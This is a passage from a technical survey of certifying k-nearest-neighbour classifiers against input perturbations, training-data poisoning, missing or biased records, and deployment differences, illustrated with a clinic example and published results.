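Ranzato and colleagues removed the remaining imprecision in 2025 with a sound and complete verifier. It divides space into hypercubes and uses an "adversarial proximity precedence graph", in which each node is a stored example and directed edges record the examples' relative proximity to the perturbation set. The verifier follows paths of k examples whose order is consistent with these proximity conditions, and collects the most common label along each path. The classifier is stable if and only if every path gives the same label.

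The four-point example shows why recording the order of pairs helps. If both features vary by up to 0.6, the pairwise formula proves that (0, 1), (0, −1.2) and (2, 0) are each nearer than (3, 0) everywhere in this box. These three examples always come before (3, 0), so no path of three can include it. Every path contains the two A examples and (2, 0), in some order, so the 3-NN label is A. The same argument works for every half-width below 0.9, which is the exact limit for 3-NN.

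For 1-NN in the same box, comparing pairs is not enough. The B example (2, 0) is nearer than the A example (0, 1) at the corner (0.6, −0.6), and nearer than the other A example, (0, −1.2), at the corner (0.6, 0.6). Neither A example is nearer than (2, 0) throughout the box, so the pairwise comparisons allow a path that starts with (2, 0) and gives the label B. But no input in the box is nearer to (2, 0) than to both A examples, so this path is impossible, and a complete verifier has to detect that.

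Dividing the box is one way to remove the false path. If the box is cut along the horizontal line at −0.1, (0, 1) is always nearer than (2, 0) in the upper piece, and (0, −1.2) is always nearer than (2, 0) in the lower piece. The false path disappears from both pieces, and the label is A. With this cut, the pairwise test certifies every half-width below 0.7, the exact value. A cut through the middle of the box would certify half-widths only up to 0.64, so the position of the cut matters. Halving the box in every feature is impractical when there are many features, because d features produce 2^d pieces. Even the 14 features of the Australian dataset would produce 16,384.

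Another method tests all the conditions for a path together. With Euclidean distance, each condition is a linear inequality in the input's features, so a linear program can determine whether any point of the box satisfies all of them. For a given order of k neighbours, it is enough to require that each neighbour is no farther away than the next, and that the last is no farther away than any example outside the path. This takes n − 1 conditions for n stored examples, fewer than the k(n − k) that Yang and colleagues use for an unordered set of k neighbours, but each set of three neighbours has six possible orders to test.

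The number of paths is the main obstacle to an exact search. Even if only ten examples could be among the neighbours anywhere in the box, there would be up to 720 paths for k = 3 and 604,800 for k = 7. Pairwise comparisons rule out many of these, and the verifier can stop as soon as it finds two genuine paths with different labels. The search is hardest for a wide box in a crowded part of the data, where few pairs have a fixed order. GeoAdEx, the search through Voronoi cells by Sitawarin and colleagues, can also give exact answers in principle, but it rarely completes an exact search for k above 1.

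Ranzato and colleagues report that their verifier certifies significantly more inputs than earlier techniques on widely used datasets and remains scalable. The improvement can come only from stable inputs that the earlier methods failed to certify, so it should be small on Australian, where NAVe already certifies most inputs. It could be larger on Letter, if overlapping intervals do cause the low rate there.

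A complete verifier can also show that a measurement error could change a patient's referral, which the clinic cannot conclude when NAVe returns two labels. If the exact search finds paths with different labels, some combination of readings within the tolerances changes the referral, and a linear program can produce those readings for a doctor to examine. NAVe is fast and every certificate it gives is valid, so the clinic could run it first and use the exact search only for the patients it leaves undecided.

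## Certifying predictions against changes to the training data

The certificates described so far assume that the training data stays the same. Someone who can edit that data can change the predicted label without changing the input, by adding or removing training examples or by changing their labels or features. Data poisoning means making such edits in order to change predictions. Accidental errors have the same effects, so a certificate against poisoning also covers typing errors that stay within its limits.

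### How few examples an attacker needs

An attacker can change the 1-NN label of one known input by adding a single example with the desired label at the input's position. For 7-NN, four such copies form a majority whatever the other neighbours are. An attacker with many targets would like each added example to flip several of them. For 1-NN, Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, draw a ball around each target that reaches to its nearest training example. An added example inside the ball becomes the target's new nearest neighbour, so the best position is where the most balls overlap. Finding that position is NP-hard, but their search, which builds up groups of overlapping balls one ball at a time, can stop early and still return a good position.

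Researchers attacked 1-NN classifiers that stored 10,000 MNIST images or 6,000 sensor recordings of human movement, with 50 targets for each attack. Adding ten examples, or 0.1% of the MNIST data, changed the predicted labels of more than half the targets on both datasets.

Having many features helps the attacker. On small synthetic datasets, one added example flipped an average of 27 per cent of the targets in two dimensions and all of them in 32. Vartanian and colleagues therefore tried reducing the number of features as a defence. Cutting them from 784 to 32 on MNIST lowered the attacker's success by 12 to 26 per cent, depending on the number of added examples, and raised the error rate only from 10.2 to 10.3 per cent. On the movement data, success fell by only 8 to 11 per cent and the error rate rose from 8.7 to 11.1 per cent. These figures come from one attack, and a better one might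 succeed more often.

For k = 1, if every step of the search runs to completion, the attack is guaranteed to flip at least 63 per cent as many targets as the best possible attack with the same number of added examples. So if it flips 10 targets, no such attack can flip more than 15. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives a comparable guarantee for attacks that change labels, but the running time of its algorithm grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm is of little use for images.

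### Counting the votes

A much simpler calculation gives a certificate for a single input. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, start from the votes. Suppose label a leads with s_a votes and label b comes second with s_b. One edited example can take at most one vote from a and give at most one to b, so it shrinks the lead by at most 2. After e edits the lead is at least s_a − s_b − 2e, and a still wins as long as this is positive. The label therefore survives

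e* = ⌈(s_a − s_b) / 2⌉ − 1

edits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If a wins ties against b, the developer can add 1 to the lead before halving it.

If k = 7, with six votes for A and one for B, the lead is 5, so e* = 2. Two edits leave A ahead by at least 4 to 3, but a third can put B ahead 4 to 3.

The formula covers every kind of edit, but some kinds are less dangerous than others. An added example replaces the farthest of the seven neighbours, while the eighth-nearest example replaces a removed neighbour. Suppose the single B vote comes from one of the four nearest examples, the eighth, ninth and tenth nearest are also A, and everything beyond them is B.

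| Three edits | Vote afterwards | Edits of this kind that the label survives |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel three A neighbours as B | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| Add three B examples next to the input | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| Move three distant B examples next to the input | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| Remove three A neighbours | 6 to 1 | 5 |

Removing A neighbours does not change the vote at first, because other A examples replace them. The formula certifies only two removals here because it uses only the seven nearest neighbours. *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Fan and Koutris, 2022) gives an exact test for removals when k is fixed. The test works outwards from the input and keeps the k examples most favourable to the rival label, dropping examples of the leading label first. This takes little longer than sorting the examples by distance, however many removals the developer wants to cover.

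The choice of k limits how many added examples a label can survive. Anyone who can add more than k/2 examples can outvote the remaining neighbours, so a label can survive at most k/2 additions. A 7-NN label survives at most three, and a 1-NN label survives none. Removals have no such limit, and a 1-NN input deep inside its own class might keep its label after hundreds of them.

The vote count also certifies predictions against edits that have already been made. If someone may have made up to e edits, the clean dataset is at most e edits away from the one in use, so an input with e* of at least e would have received the same label from the clean data. Ties in distance must be broken in a way that an attacker cannot exploit. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking tied examples by a cryptographic hash of their contents, so that an edit to one example cannot change the order of the others.

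The same count covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants training examples containing a trigger, such as a small white square, so that any later input with the trigger receives a label the attacker chose. The developer can count the votes for an input with the trigger just as for any other input.

### Certifying several inputs together

A developer can find the certified accuracy on a test set by counting the correctly classified inputs with an e* of at least e. This is pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose a different set of edits for every input, when a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

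Jia and colleagues use this with radius-based neighbours, where every stored example within a fixed distance of the input votes. Suppose one input has label 0 with a lead of 5 votes, another has label 1 with a lead of 5, and the attacker can edit three examples. The attacker can flip either prediction alone. To flip both, the attacker could place three new examples where they vote against both leading labels, which cuts each lead to 2. Each input must then also lose two votes for its leading label. Those votes come from different stored examples, because one input must lose examples labelled 0 and the other must lose examples labelled 1. This takes four removals, but the attacker has only three edits, so at least one prediction stays the same and the pair has a certified accuracy of one half instead of zero.

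This argument applies only to inputs with different predicted labels, so the developer divides the test set into groups in which no two inputs share a predicted label. The argument fails for k-NN because the number of voters is fixed, so a single added example can push a vote for the leading label out of many neighbourhoods at once without removing anything from the dataset.

Jia and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with k = 5,000 for k-NN. When an attacker could edit 1,000 of the MNIST training examples, joint certification raised the certified accuracy of the radius rule by 15.1 per cent (this and the next two figures are apparently percentage points). The resulting accuracy was 22.9 per cent higher than that of bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and combines their votes. It was 40.8 per cent higher than that of Deep Partition Aggregation,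 which trains one classifier on each of many separate parts of the data. One edited example can corrupt two or more voters in these methods but only one in a nearest-neighbour vote.

To survive 1,000 edits, a prediction needs a lead of about 2,000 votes, which is why k is so large. A large k lowers accuracy because the vote includes many examples that are not much like the input. Better features reduce this loss. On CIFAR-10 with 500 edits, using features from CLIP, a neural network trained on 400 million images with captions, raised the certified accuracy of k-NN by 43.0 per cent. The developer no longer has to trust all of the 50,000 labelled photographs, but the certificate assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP, so the developer has to trust the 400 million images from elsewhere that it was trained on.

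### When the data also choose k

All these calculations hold k fixed, but developers often choose k by cross-validation. They divide the stored examples into, say, ten groups, classify each group using the other nine, and keep the value of k that makes the fewest errors. An attacker can then change a predicted label by editing examples far from the input so that cross-validation selects a different k. In the four-point example, the input (0.8, 0) has label B with k = 1 and label A with k = 3, so anyone who can switch k between these values can change the label without altering any of the input's neighbours.

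Li, Wang and Wang call the vote count unsound for this reason. That criticism is fair if the developer chooses k using the same data, but a developer who fixes k in advance, or chooses it using data the attacker cannot reach, can still rely on the count.

Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, cover the indirect route by finding every k that cross-validation could select. They suppose that up to n of the stored examples are malicious additions and ask whether removing them could change the label. For each candidate k, they calculate the lowest and highest possible cross-validation error after the removals. Suppose k = 3 would make between 8 and 12 errors, k = 5 between 9 and 14, and k = 7 between 13 and 17. Then k = 7 can never be selected, because k = 3 always makes fewer errors. The method certifies the input if its label stays the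 same under both k = 3 and k = 5 after any removal of up to n examples.

This method cannot tell an unstable label from one that it has merely failed to certify. In principle a developer could try every possible removal, but there are more than 10^530 ways to remove 180 examples from 60,000. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, therefore combine certification with a search:

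1. For every candidate k, take the k + n nearest examples and remove n with the leading label. If the same label wins every time, certify the input.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest number of neighbours whose removal could change the label for each k, and discard every set of removals that includes fewer.
3. Try the remaining sets one by one, and update the cross-validation errors instead of recalculating them from the beginning. If a set changes the label, report it as a counterexample.

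They stopped the search after 30 minutes per input. The table gives their results, with the share of inputs that the two earlier methods left undecided. HAR contains smartphone recordings of human activity.

| Dataset | Removals (n) | Certified | Label can change | Undecided | Seconds per input | Undecided by 2022 method | Undecided by vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 | 26.7% | 100% |
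| Digits | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 | 19.4% | 100% |
| HAR | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 | 94.5% | 100% |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 | 25.0% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 | 64.0% | 90.0% |

The search decides nearly every input, but except on Iris, which has only 15 test inputs, it certifies almost none that the 2022 method had not already certified. Instead, it shows that most of the inputs the 2022 method left undecided are unstable. This matters most on Letter, where 94.5 per cent were left undecided and a developer might otherwise have hoped that a better verifier would certify them. The 2022 method took about a second per input, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs only the certificates.

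The comparison with the vote count is not entirely fair, because the two methods cover different attacks. The vote count allows for additions, removals and relabelling, so it cannot certify n = 190 unless k is at least 380. The certificates of Li and colleagues cover only malicious additions that are already in the data, not the deletion or relabelling of genuine records.

On the two smallest datasets, Li and colleagues compared their method with an exhaustive one that tries every removal. For Iris with n = 2, both methods certified 14 inputs and found a counterexample for the fifteenth. The new method took an average of 5 seconds per input, and the exhaustive one took 3,086 seconds.

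### Small errors in every record

Counting votes can certify a prediction when a few training examples may change completely. It does not help when every stored glucose reading may be slightly wrong, because every example that votes may then have shifted.

Moving every stored example by −δ has the same effect as moving the input by δ, because distance depends only on the difference between the input and the stored example. An input certificate of radius r therefore also covers a common offset of up to r in the stored data, such as the error of a single meter that always read too high.

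This equivalence does not hold when records move separately. In the four-point example, an attacker can push both A examples away from z while pulling (2, 0) towards it, and no movement of the input has the same effect. The table gives the 1-NN limits for z.

| What can move | Each point within a disc (l2) | Each point within a box (l∞) |
|---|---|---|
| The input, or all stored examples together | 0.707 | 0.700 |
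| Every stored example separately | 0.500 | 0.464 |

The values in the lower row equal those that the triangle inequality and interval verification gave for a moved input. Both methods treat the distances as independent, which is correct when each stored example moves independently but pessimistic when only the input moves.

With two classes and an odd k, an exact test needs only one run of the classifier. The developer puts every training example of the leading class at the far end of its distance range and every other example at the near end, then counts the votes. This is the worst case, because an attacker can make all these moves at once. The certificate also covers changes to the input, since moving the input affects the distances in the same way as shifting every training example by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the input can move by r and each example by s, a certificate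 for r + s covers both.

### Missing and contradictory records

A stored record with a missing value can be treated as an example that could be at any of several known positions. In *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) list the candidate values for each incomplete record and call each way of filling in the whole dataset a possible world. A prediction is certain if the classifier gives the input the same label in every possible world.

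With N records and up to M candidates for each, there can be M^N possible worlds. A hundred incomplete records with ten candidates each give 10^100. With two classes, the developer does not have to run k-NN in every world, and can again choose the farthest candidate for every record of the leading class and the nearest for every other record. Karlaš and colleagues show that this check takes time proportional to N × M. They can also count the worlds that support each label in polynomial time, which helps the developer decide which blanks to fill in first.

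If a prediction is certain, filling in the missing values later cannot change it, provided that the true values are among the candidates and the labels are correct. If the predictions for every input in a large validation set are certain, further cleaning is therefore unlikely to improve the classifier. Fan and Koutris extend the method to missing values that can lie anywhere in an interval, where only the smallest and largest possible distances matter. Their algorithm takes linear time and works for any number of classes. It should also handle records that move independently within boxes, because such a record is equivalent to one where every feature is missing but has a known interval.

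Records can also contradict each other. Suppose a clinic's database has a rule that each patient number has only one date of birth, but two records share a number and have different dates. At least one record is wrong, and nobody knows which. A *repair* is a subset of the records that obeys every rule, chosen so that adding back any discarded record would break a rule. Fan and Koutris certify a label if the classifier predicts it whichever repair is used as the training data.

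Whether this is feasible depends on the rules. Each rule has a set of determining columns, such as the patient number above. A polynomial-time algorithm exists if these sets form a chain, in which each set contains the one before it, as with the rules "clinic determines region" and "clinic and patient number determine date of birth". If the rules are not equivalent to any that form such a chain, the problem is coNP-complete, even for 1-NN. This can happen with just two simple rules, such as "patient number determines insurance number" and "insurance number determines patient number".

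With these two rules, each record links one patient number to one insurance number, and a repair is a set of records that have no patient number or insurance number in common. The proof places all the records labelled 0 nearer to the input than any labelled 1. The 1-NN label can then be 1 only if some repair avoids every record labelled 0, and deciding whether such a repair exists is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. This is a worst case, and a clinic with five contradictory pairs has at most 32 repairs to check. With a single rule based on patient numbers, Fan and Koutris's algorithm takes only linear time.

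### Biased labels

Some wrong labels follow a pattern. For example, if doctors referred too few patients from one ethnic group in the past, that group's records are labelled "no referral" too often. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023) addresses this kind of bias. For a fixed k, a vote count that uses the direction of the bias can give a tighter bound than the general formula.

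Suppose 7-NN votes 6 to 1 for "no referral", and two of the six records belong to the affected group. Correcting the bias could change at most those two votes, leaving a 4 to 3 majority, so the label is safe even if hundreds of other records from the group are wrong. If three of the six belong to the group, the corrected vote could be 3 to 4, and the clinic should review the case. A prediction of "refer" is always safe, because corrections can only add votes for it.

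To certify individual fairness as well, the clinic has to repeat the count for every version of the patient that it wants to treat alike, such as the same readings with a different recorded ethnicity. Each version may have different neighbours, and all of them must get the same label after any correction. If the clinic chose k by cross-validation on the biased records, it also has to repeat the count for every k that it might have chosen using the corrected records.

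## Changing the classifier so that more inputs can be certified

A verifier may certify too few inputs because of its own limitations rather than the classifier's. In 2020 Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann used the triangle inequality to certify a classifier that compares MNIST images with learned prototypes. The classifier's certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58 was 34.4 per cent. Voráček and Hein later computed exact radii for the same classifier and found that it was robust on 67.1 per cent of the test images at that radius.

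If the exact radii are still too small, the developer has to change the classifier. The main options are to choose a different k, delete some stored examples, replace them with prototypes, or learn a new distance. Each option produces a new classifier, so the old certificates no longer apply and the verifier has to run again.

### Choosing k

A single mislabelled example changes the 1-NN label throughout its Voronoi cell. With a larger k, its neighbours can outvote it, but how much this helps depends on the amount of data.

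Yizhen Wang, Somesh Jha and Kamalika Chaudhuri consider noisy labels in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, meaning that the same input could have either of two labels. They prove that if k stays fixed while the dataset grows, ε* shrinks towards 0 for every input in a noisy region. (The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread continuously and that the label probabilities change gradually.)

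If one label in ten is wrong, a group of three neighbours has a wrong majority 2.8 per cent of the time. As the dataset grows, neighbours move closer together, until even a tiny ball around an input contains 200 separate groups of three. The chance that at least one of them has a wrong majority is then 99.7 per cent, and the 3-NN label changes somewhere in the ball. With 9-NN, only about one group in 1,100 has a wrong majority, so the dataset must grow larger before the same thing happens.

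Ordinary accuracy is a poor indicator of shrinking certified radii. With a tenth of the labels wrong, 1-NN still agrees with 82 per cent of equally noisy test labels in the limit of infinite training data, although its radii have shrunk to zero. A developer who leaves k at 3 and keeps collecting noisy records should therefore expect the certified radii to fall eventually.

To avoid this, k has to grow with the data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), for n examples with d features, k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every input its more probable label, the most accurate choice possible. With k this large, each label's share of the vote is close to its true probability in every neighbourhood at once.

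The formula gives impractically large values of k for many datasets. Ignoring the theorem's constants, it gives k = 174 for 2,000 examples with two features, but about 22,750 for MNIST. That is more than a third of the MNIST training set and more than three times the number of examples of any one digit. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high to use.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, found a much weaker condition for a slightly different goal. Their ideal classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal one wherever data occur, and gives any other point the label of the nearest place where data occur. k-NN approaches this ideal if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. Otherwise it can fail to. The threshold is log n because the number of separate neighbourhoods grows roughly in proportion to n, while the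 chance of a wrong majority in each falls exponentially with k. If k is only a fixed multiple of log n, wrong majorities persist where the two labels are almost equally likely.

The natural logarithm of 60,000 is about 11, so this result allows for a k far below 22,750. However, the result describes only what happens as n grows without limit, so it cannot be used to find a sufficient k for a particular dataset.

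A large k is unnecessary if the labels are clean and the classes are well separated. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) prove that when the classes are more than 2r apart, even 1-NN becomes robust on almost every input at any radius below r. They confirm this on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, where the share of robust test inputs approaches 100 per cent as the training set grows.

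A larger k can also make the classifier more robust without letting the developer certify more inputs, because the sorting bound becomes looser, as the Binary-MNIST results suggested. The case for a large k is stronger when the threat is edited training data, because the vote count can then certify more edits.

### What more data cannot fix

More data does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness when the classes overlap. For example, a small island of inputs where label 0 is slightly more likely may be surrounded by inputs where label 1 is more likely. If the classifier labels the island 0, an attacker can change the predicted label of every input within r of the island's edge. If it labels the island 1, like the surrounding inputs, it gets slightly more than half of the island's inputs wrong. When the island is small enough, labelling it 1 causes fewer errors under attack.

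Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derived optimal rates for this trade-off. They measure how far a classifier's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error. In one of their examples, with a single feature, the smallest excess that any method can guarantee is of order n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). The first term falls as the dataset size n grows, but the second does not depend on n and would remain even if the developer knew the label probabilities exactly.

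When r = n^(−1/2) in this example, the best excess under attack is of order n^(−3/8), but it rises to order n^(−1/3) for a method that also has the best possible rate of ordinary accuracy. With a million examples, the second figure is about 1.8 times the first, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues reach the optimal rates with a classifier that fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell of a grid, rather than with k-NN. It uses larger cells for larger attacks, which smooths away small islands.

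### Removing examples

A developer can remove such islands from the stored data before running k-NN. Yang and colleagues call their method adversarial pruning. For a chosen r, it deletes as few examples as possible so that the remaining examples of different classes are more than 2r apart:

1. Link every pair of examples that have different labels and are no more than 2r apart.
2. Find the smallest set of examples that includes at least one end of every link.
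3. Delete this set and run k-NN on the rest.

The second step is the minimum vertex cover problem. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves it in time proportional to m√n, where m is the number of links. With three or more classes it is NP-hard, but a greedy method still separates the classes fully and deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

In the four-point example with r = 1.2, both A examples are less than 2r = 2.4 from the B example at (2, 0), and no other pair of opposite labels is that close. Deleting (2, 0) removes both links. The 1-NN radius for z = (0, 0) rises from 0.707 to 1.304, because the nearest B cell now belongs to (3, 0). However, the radius for an input at (2, 0) falls from 1.118 to 0.632. The prediction at (1.2, 0) also changes from B to A, which is an error if its true label is B.

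Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine two-class datasets with features scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives their 1-NN results for r = 0.3. The radii are exact l∞ values averaged over 100 correctly classified inputs. The accuracies come from 200 test inputs, so accuracy differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

| Dataset | Examples removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean ε* before | Mean ε* after |
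|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 7% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 0.151 | 0.249 |
| Breast cancer | 2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.137 | 0.193 |
| Covtype | 29% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 33% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 39% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress or sandal | 13% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 0.075 | 0.089 |
| Fourclass | 32% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.090 | 0.278 |
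| Halfmoon | 43% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0.058 | 0.161 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 14% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.070 | 0.097 |

The mean radius rose on every dataset, but the loss of accuracy varied widely, with none on Breast cancer and Australian and 25 points on Fourclass. Several values of r are worth trying. On Halfmoon, pruning with r = 0.1 removed only 15 per cent of the examples and gave a mean radius of 0.151 at 91.5 per cent accuracy, which is most of the gain in radius with almost no loss of accuracy.

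A large mean radius can also be a sign that the classifier no longer separates the classes. With r = 0.5 on Diabetes, the pruned 3-NN classifier gave every input the same label and was still right 66 per cent of the time. Its output is perfectly stable, but it is useless for finding patients with diabetes. The developer should therefore check the accuracy for each class after pruning.

Pruning with r = 0.3 does not give a certified radius of 0.3, as the last row of the table shows. Yang and colleagues separated the classes in l∞ but used Euclidean neighbours, and separation does not extend the same protection to new inputs in any case. (They had also reduced the images to 25 features, so these radii are not changes in pixel brightness.)

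Adversarial training instead adds attacked copies of the training examples with their original labels. It lowered the mean 1-NN radius on eight of the nine datasets. A likely reason is that some copies land among examples of the other class and create new islands.

### How well pruning works in the limit

Before Yang and colleagues' work, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri considered deleting the fewest examples but rejected the idea because the remaining set can be unstable even for large datasets. Their own method first identifies examples whose labels agree confidently with those around them. It keeps all of these and deletes as few of the others as it can. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this method matched plain pruning on four datasets and gave smaller radii on the other five.

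Theoretical results now favour plain pruning. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved in 2020 that pruning followed by k-NN approaches the classifier that is robust on the largest possible share of inputs, for any k that grows more slowly than n. That classifier can differ greatly from the most accurate one, the Bayes-optimal classifier. If the more probable label alternates over distances much shorter than r, the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust nowhere, while a classifier that always predicts 1 is robust on every input whose label is 1.

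The instability still matters if someone can edit the training data. Suppose five examples lie in a row with labels A, B, A, B, A, each slightly less than 2r from the next. Pruning deletes the two B examples. If an attacker adds one B at each end of the row, the three A examples become the smallest set to delete, and the whole area changes to B. Counting votes can certify a prediction against poisoning only if each edit affects at most one voter, so this method is not valid for a pruned classifier.

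Pruned classifiers can also perform worse than other methods on real data. Zhang and colleagues compared five classifiers on 569 breast tumours described by three features, with attacks of up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. Averaged over attack sizes, the error was 6.4 per cent for the local-polynomial classifier, about 7 per cent for two adversarially trained neural networks, 8.9 per cent for pruned k-NN and 9.6 per cent for the 1-NN method of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri. These are errors under attack, so the share of inputs that a verifier fails to certify as robust could be higher but not lower.

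### Replacing examples with prototypes

A developer can use training to position a small set of prototypes, instead of choosing which examples to keep, and certify the resulting classifier with the 1-NN methods.

Voráček and Hein train the prototypes to maximise the closed-form lower bound on ε*, averaged over the training set. They cap the bound for each training example, because otherwise training could give a few examples enormous radii and do little for the rest. A misclassified example counts as a negative distance, so training also moves the prototypes to correct errors. Training takes a few hours on a laptop. The table shows the resulting certified accuracy on MNIST for l2 changes.

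| Classifier | Accuracy | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.58 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN with all training images | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Prototypes from Saralajew and colleagues | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| 4,000 prototypes from Voráček and Hein | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| Best network with a deterministic certificate | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Randomized smoothing, less noise | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | 0% |
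| Randomized smoothing, more noise | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | 44.9% |

The 4,000 prototypes more than doubled 1-NN's certified accuracy at radius 2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy, while storing a fifteenth as many points. They also beat every deterministic network certificate in the comparison. Randomized smoothing did better at radius 1.5 but worse at radius 2. It takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

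The comparison does not prove that the prototypes are more robust than the network, because exactly 73.0 per cent of images are robust for the prototypes, while the network's share could be anywhere from the certified 62.8 per cent to the 81.9 per cent that survived attacks. The prototypes still have the advantage in a safety argument, because the developer can use only proven robustness.

Networks did much better against l∞ changes. At radius 0.3, the best network had a certified accuracy of 93.1 per cent and the best prototype classifier had 80.8 per cent. All these network results date from 2022 or earlier, so a developer choosing a classifier today should compare prototypes with newer networks.

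Euclidean prototypes are useful when the certificate has to cover several kinds of change, because only Euclidean distance allows exact radii to be computed in polynomial time for l1, l2 and l∞ changes alike. Voráček and Hein certified 85.8 per cent of MNIST test images against l1 changes of 1, l2 changes of 0.3 and l∞ changes of 0.1 together, compared with 79.2 per cent for a network trained for this purpose.

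Using prototypes does not fix a distance measure that suits the data badly. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 1,280 prototypes and Euclidean distance classified only 48.6 per cent of the test images correctly. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, place prototypes in a neural network's feature space, but they measure the classifier's robustness with attacks and do not certify it.

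Using prototypes also removes some of the reasons for choosing k-NN. An inspector can no longer trace a decision to real patients, and correcting a record has no effect until someone retrains the prototypes. Each prototype can depend on many training examples, so the vote count does not protect against poisoning either.

### Learning the distance

A developer who wants to keep the real examples can change the distance function. The squared Mahalanobis distance between x and y is (x − y)ᵀM(x − y), where M is a matrix that weights the features and their combinations. Rescaling the features by hand is the special case where M is diagonal. Metric learning chooses M from the data.

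The squares of the input's features still cancel under this distance, so the walls between Voronoi cells stay flat and the quadratic programs still give exact 1-NN radii. The l2 distance from an input z to the wall between xi, of its own class, and xj, of another class, becomes

(D(z, xj) − D(z, xi)) / (2|M(xj − xi)|),

where D is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The radius is still in the original units, so a developer can compare it fairly across different choices of M.

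In the four-point example, giving vertical differences a quarter of their usual weight raises the 1-NN radius for z from 0.707 to 0.930. The A examples differ from z only vertically, so they become much nearer while the distance to the B examples stays the same. Giving vertical differences four times their usual weight makes (0, 1) and (2, 0) equally near to z, and the radius drops to 0.

Wang and colleagues used this fraction as the training objective in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*. Their method searches for an M that makes the fraction large on average over the training examples, sampling xi and xj from the examples near each training example. Multiplying M by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the method cannot increase the fraction just by stretching every distance. The denominator also penalises a distance that is very sensitive to a direction in which the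 two classes differ.

Ordinary metric learning aims only for accuracy, and Wang and colleagues found that it can produce distances that are less robust than plain Euclidean distance. Their own method reduced both the certified error and the error under attack, without losing ordinary accuracy compared with earlier learned distances. A developer who has tuned a distance for accuracy should therefore compare its certified radii with those of the untuned distance.

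### The options compared

| Option | Best suited to | Evidence of gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger k | Noisy labels, or training data that someone may edit | Approaches the best possible robustness in theory, but the mean certified radius fell slightly on Binary-MNIST | Slower exact verification and looser bounds |
| Adversarial pruning | Overlapping classes | Mean 1-NN radius rose by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7 on nine datasets at r = 0.3 | Accuracy changed by between +1.5 and −25 points, and the vote count no longer certifies against poisoning |
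| Learned prototypes | Large datasets where the distance already works well | Certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.5 rose from 52.1% (1-NN) to 75.5% | No accuracy lost on MNIST, but decisions no longer trace to real records |
| Learned linear distance | Features that differ in scale or relevance | Lower certified error than earlier learned distances | No accuracy lost compared with earlier learned distances, but M has to be trained and then frozen |

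## Checking that the certificate holds for the deployed system

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical classifier, which compares an input with fixed stored points in exact arithmetic. But the program that runs in a clinic rescales readings before comparing them, and it may pass them through a neural network or search only part of the database. It also rounds the result of every calculation, and staff keep adding records. Any of these differences can change a label that the certificate covers.

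### Preprocessing and clipping

The certificate covers changes to the numbers that reach the classifier, but measurement errors and attackers change the raw input. The developer therefore has to know how much preprocessing can enlarge a change. Dividing blood pressure by a fixed 20 mmHg causes no trouble, because a scaled tolerance of 0.3 always means 6 mmHg. Dividing every image by its own brightest pixel is riskier, because raising that pixel from 0.5 to 1 halves every other value in the processed image.

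Rounding can also enlarge a small change. If the program rounds glucose to one decimal place, readings of 5.949 and 5.951 become 5.9 and 6.0, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1. Rounding to the nearest multiple of s adds at most s to the difference between two readings. Here s is 0.1, so a certificate for changes of up to 0.3 in the rounded reading covers changes of up to 0.2 in the raw reading.

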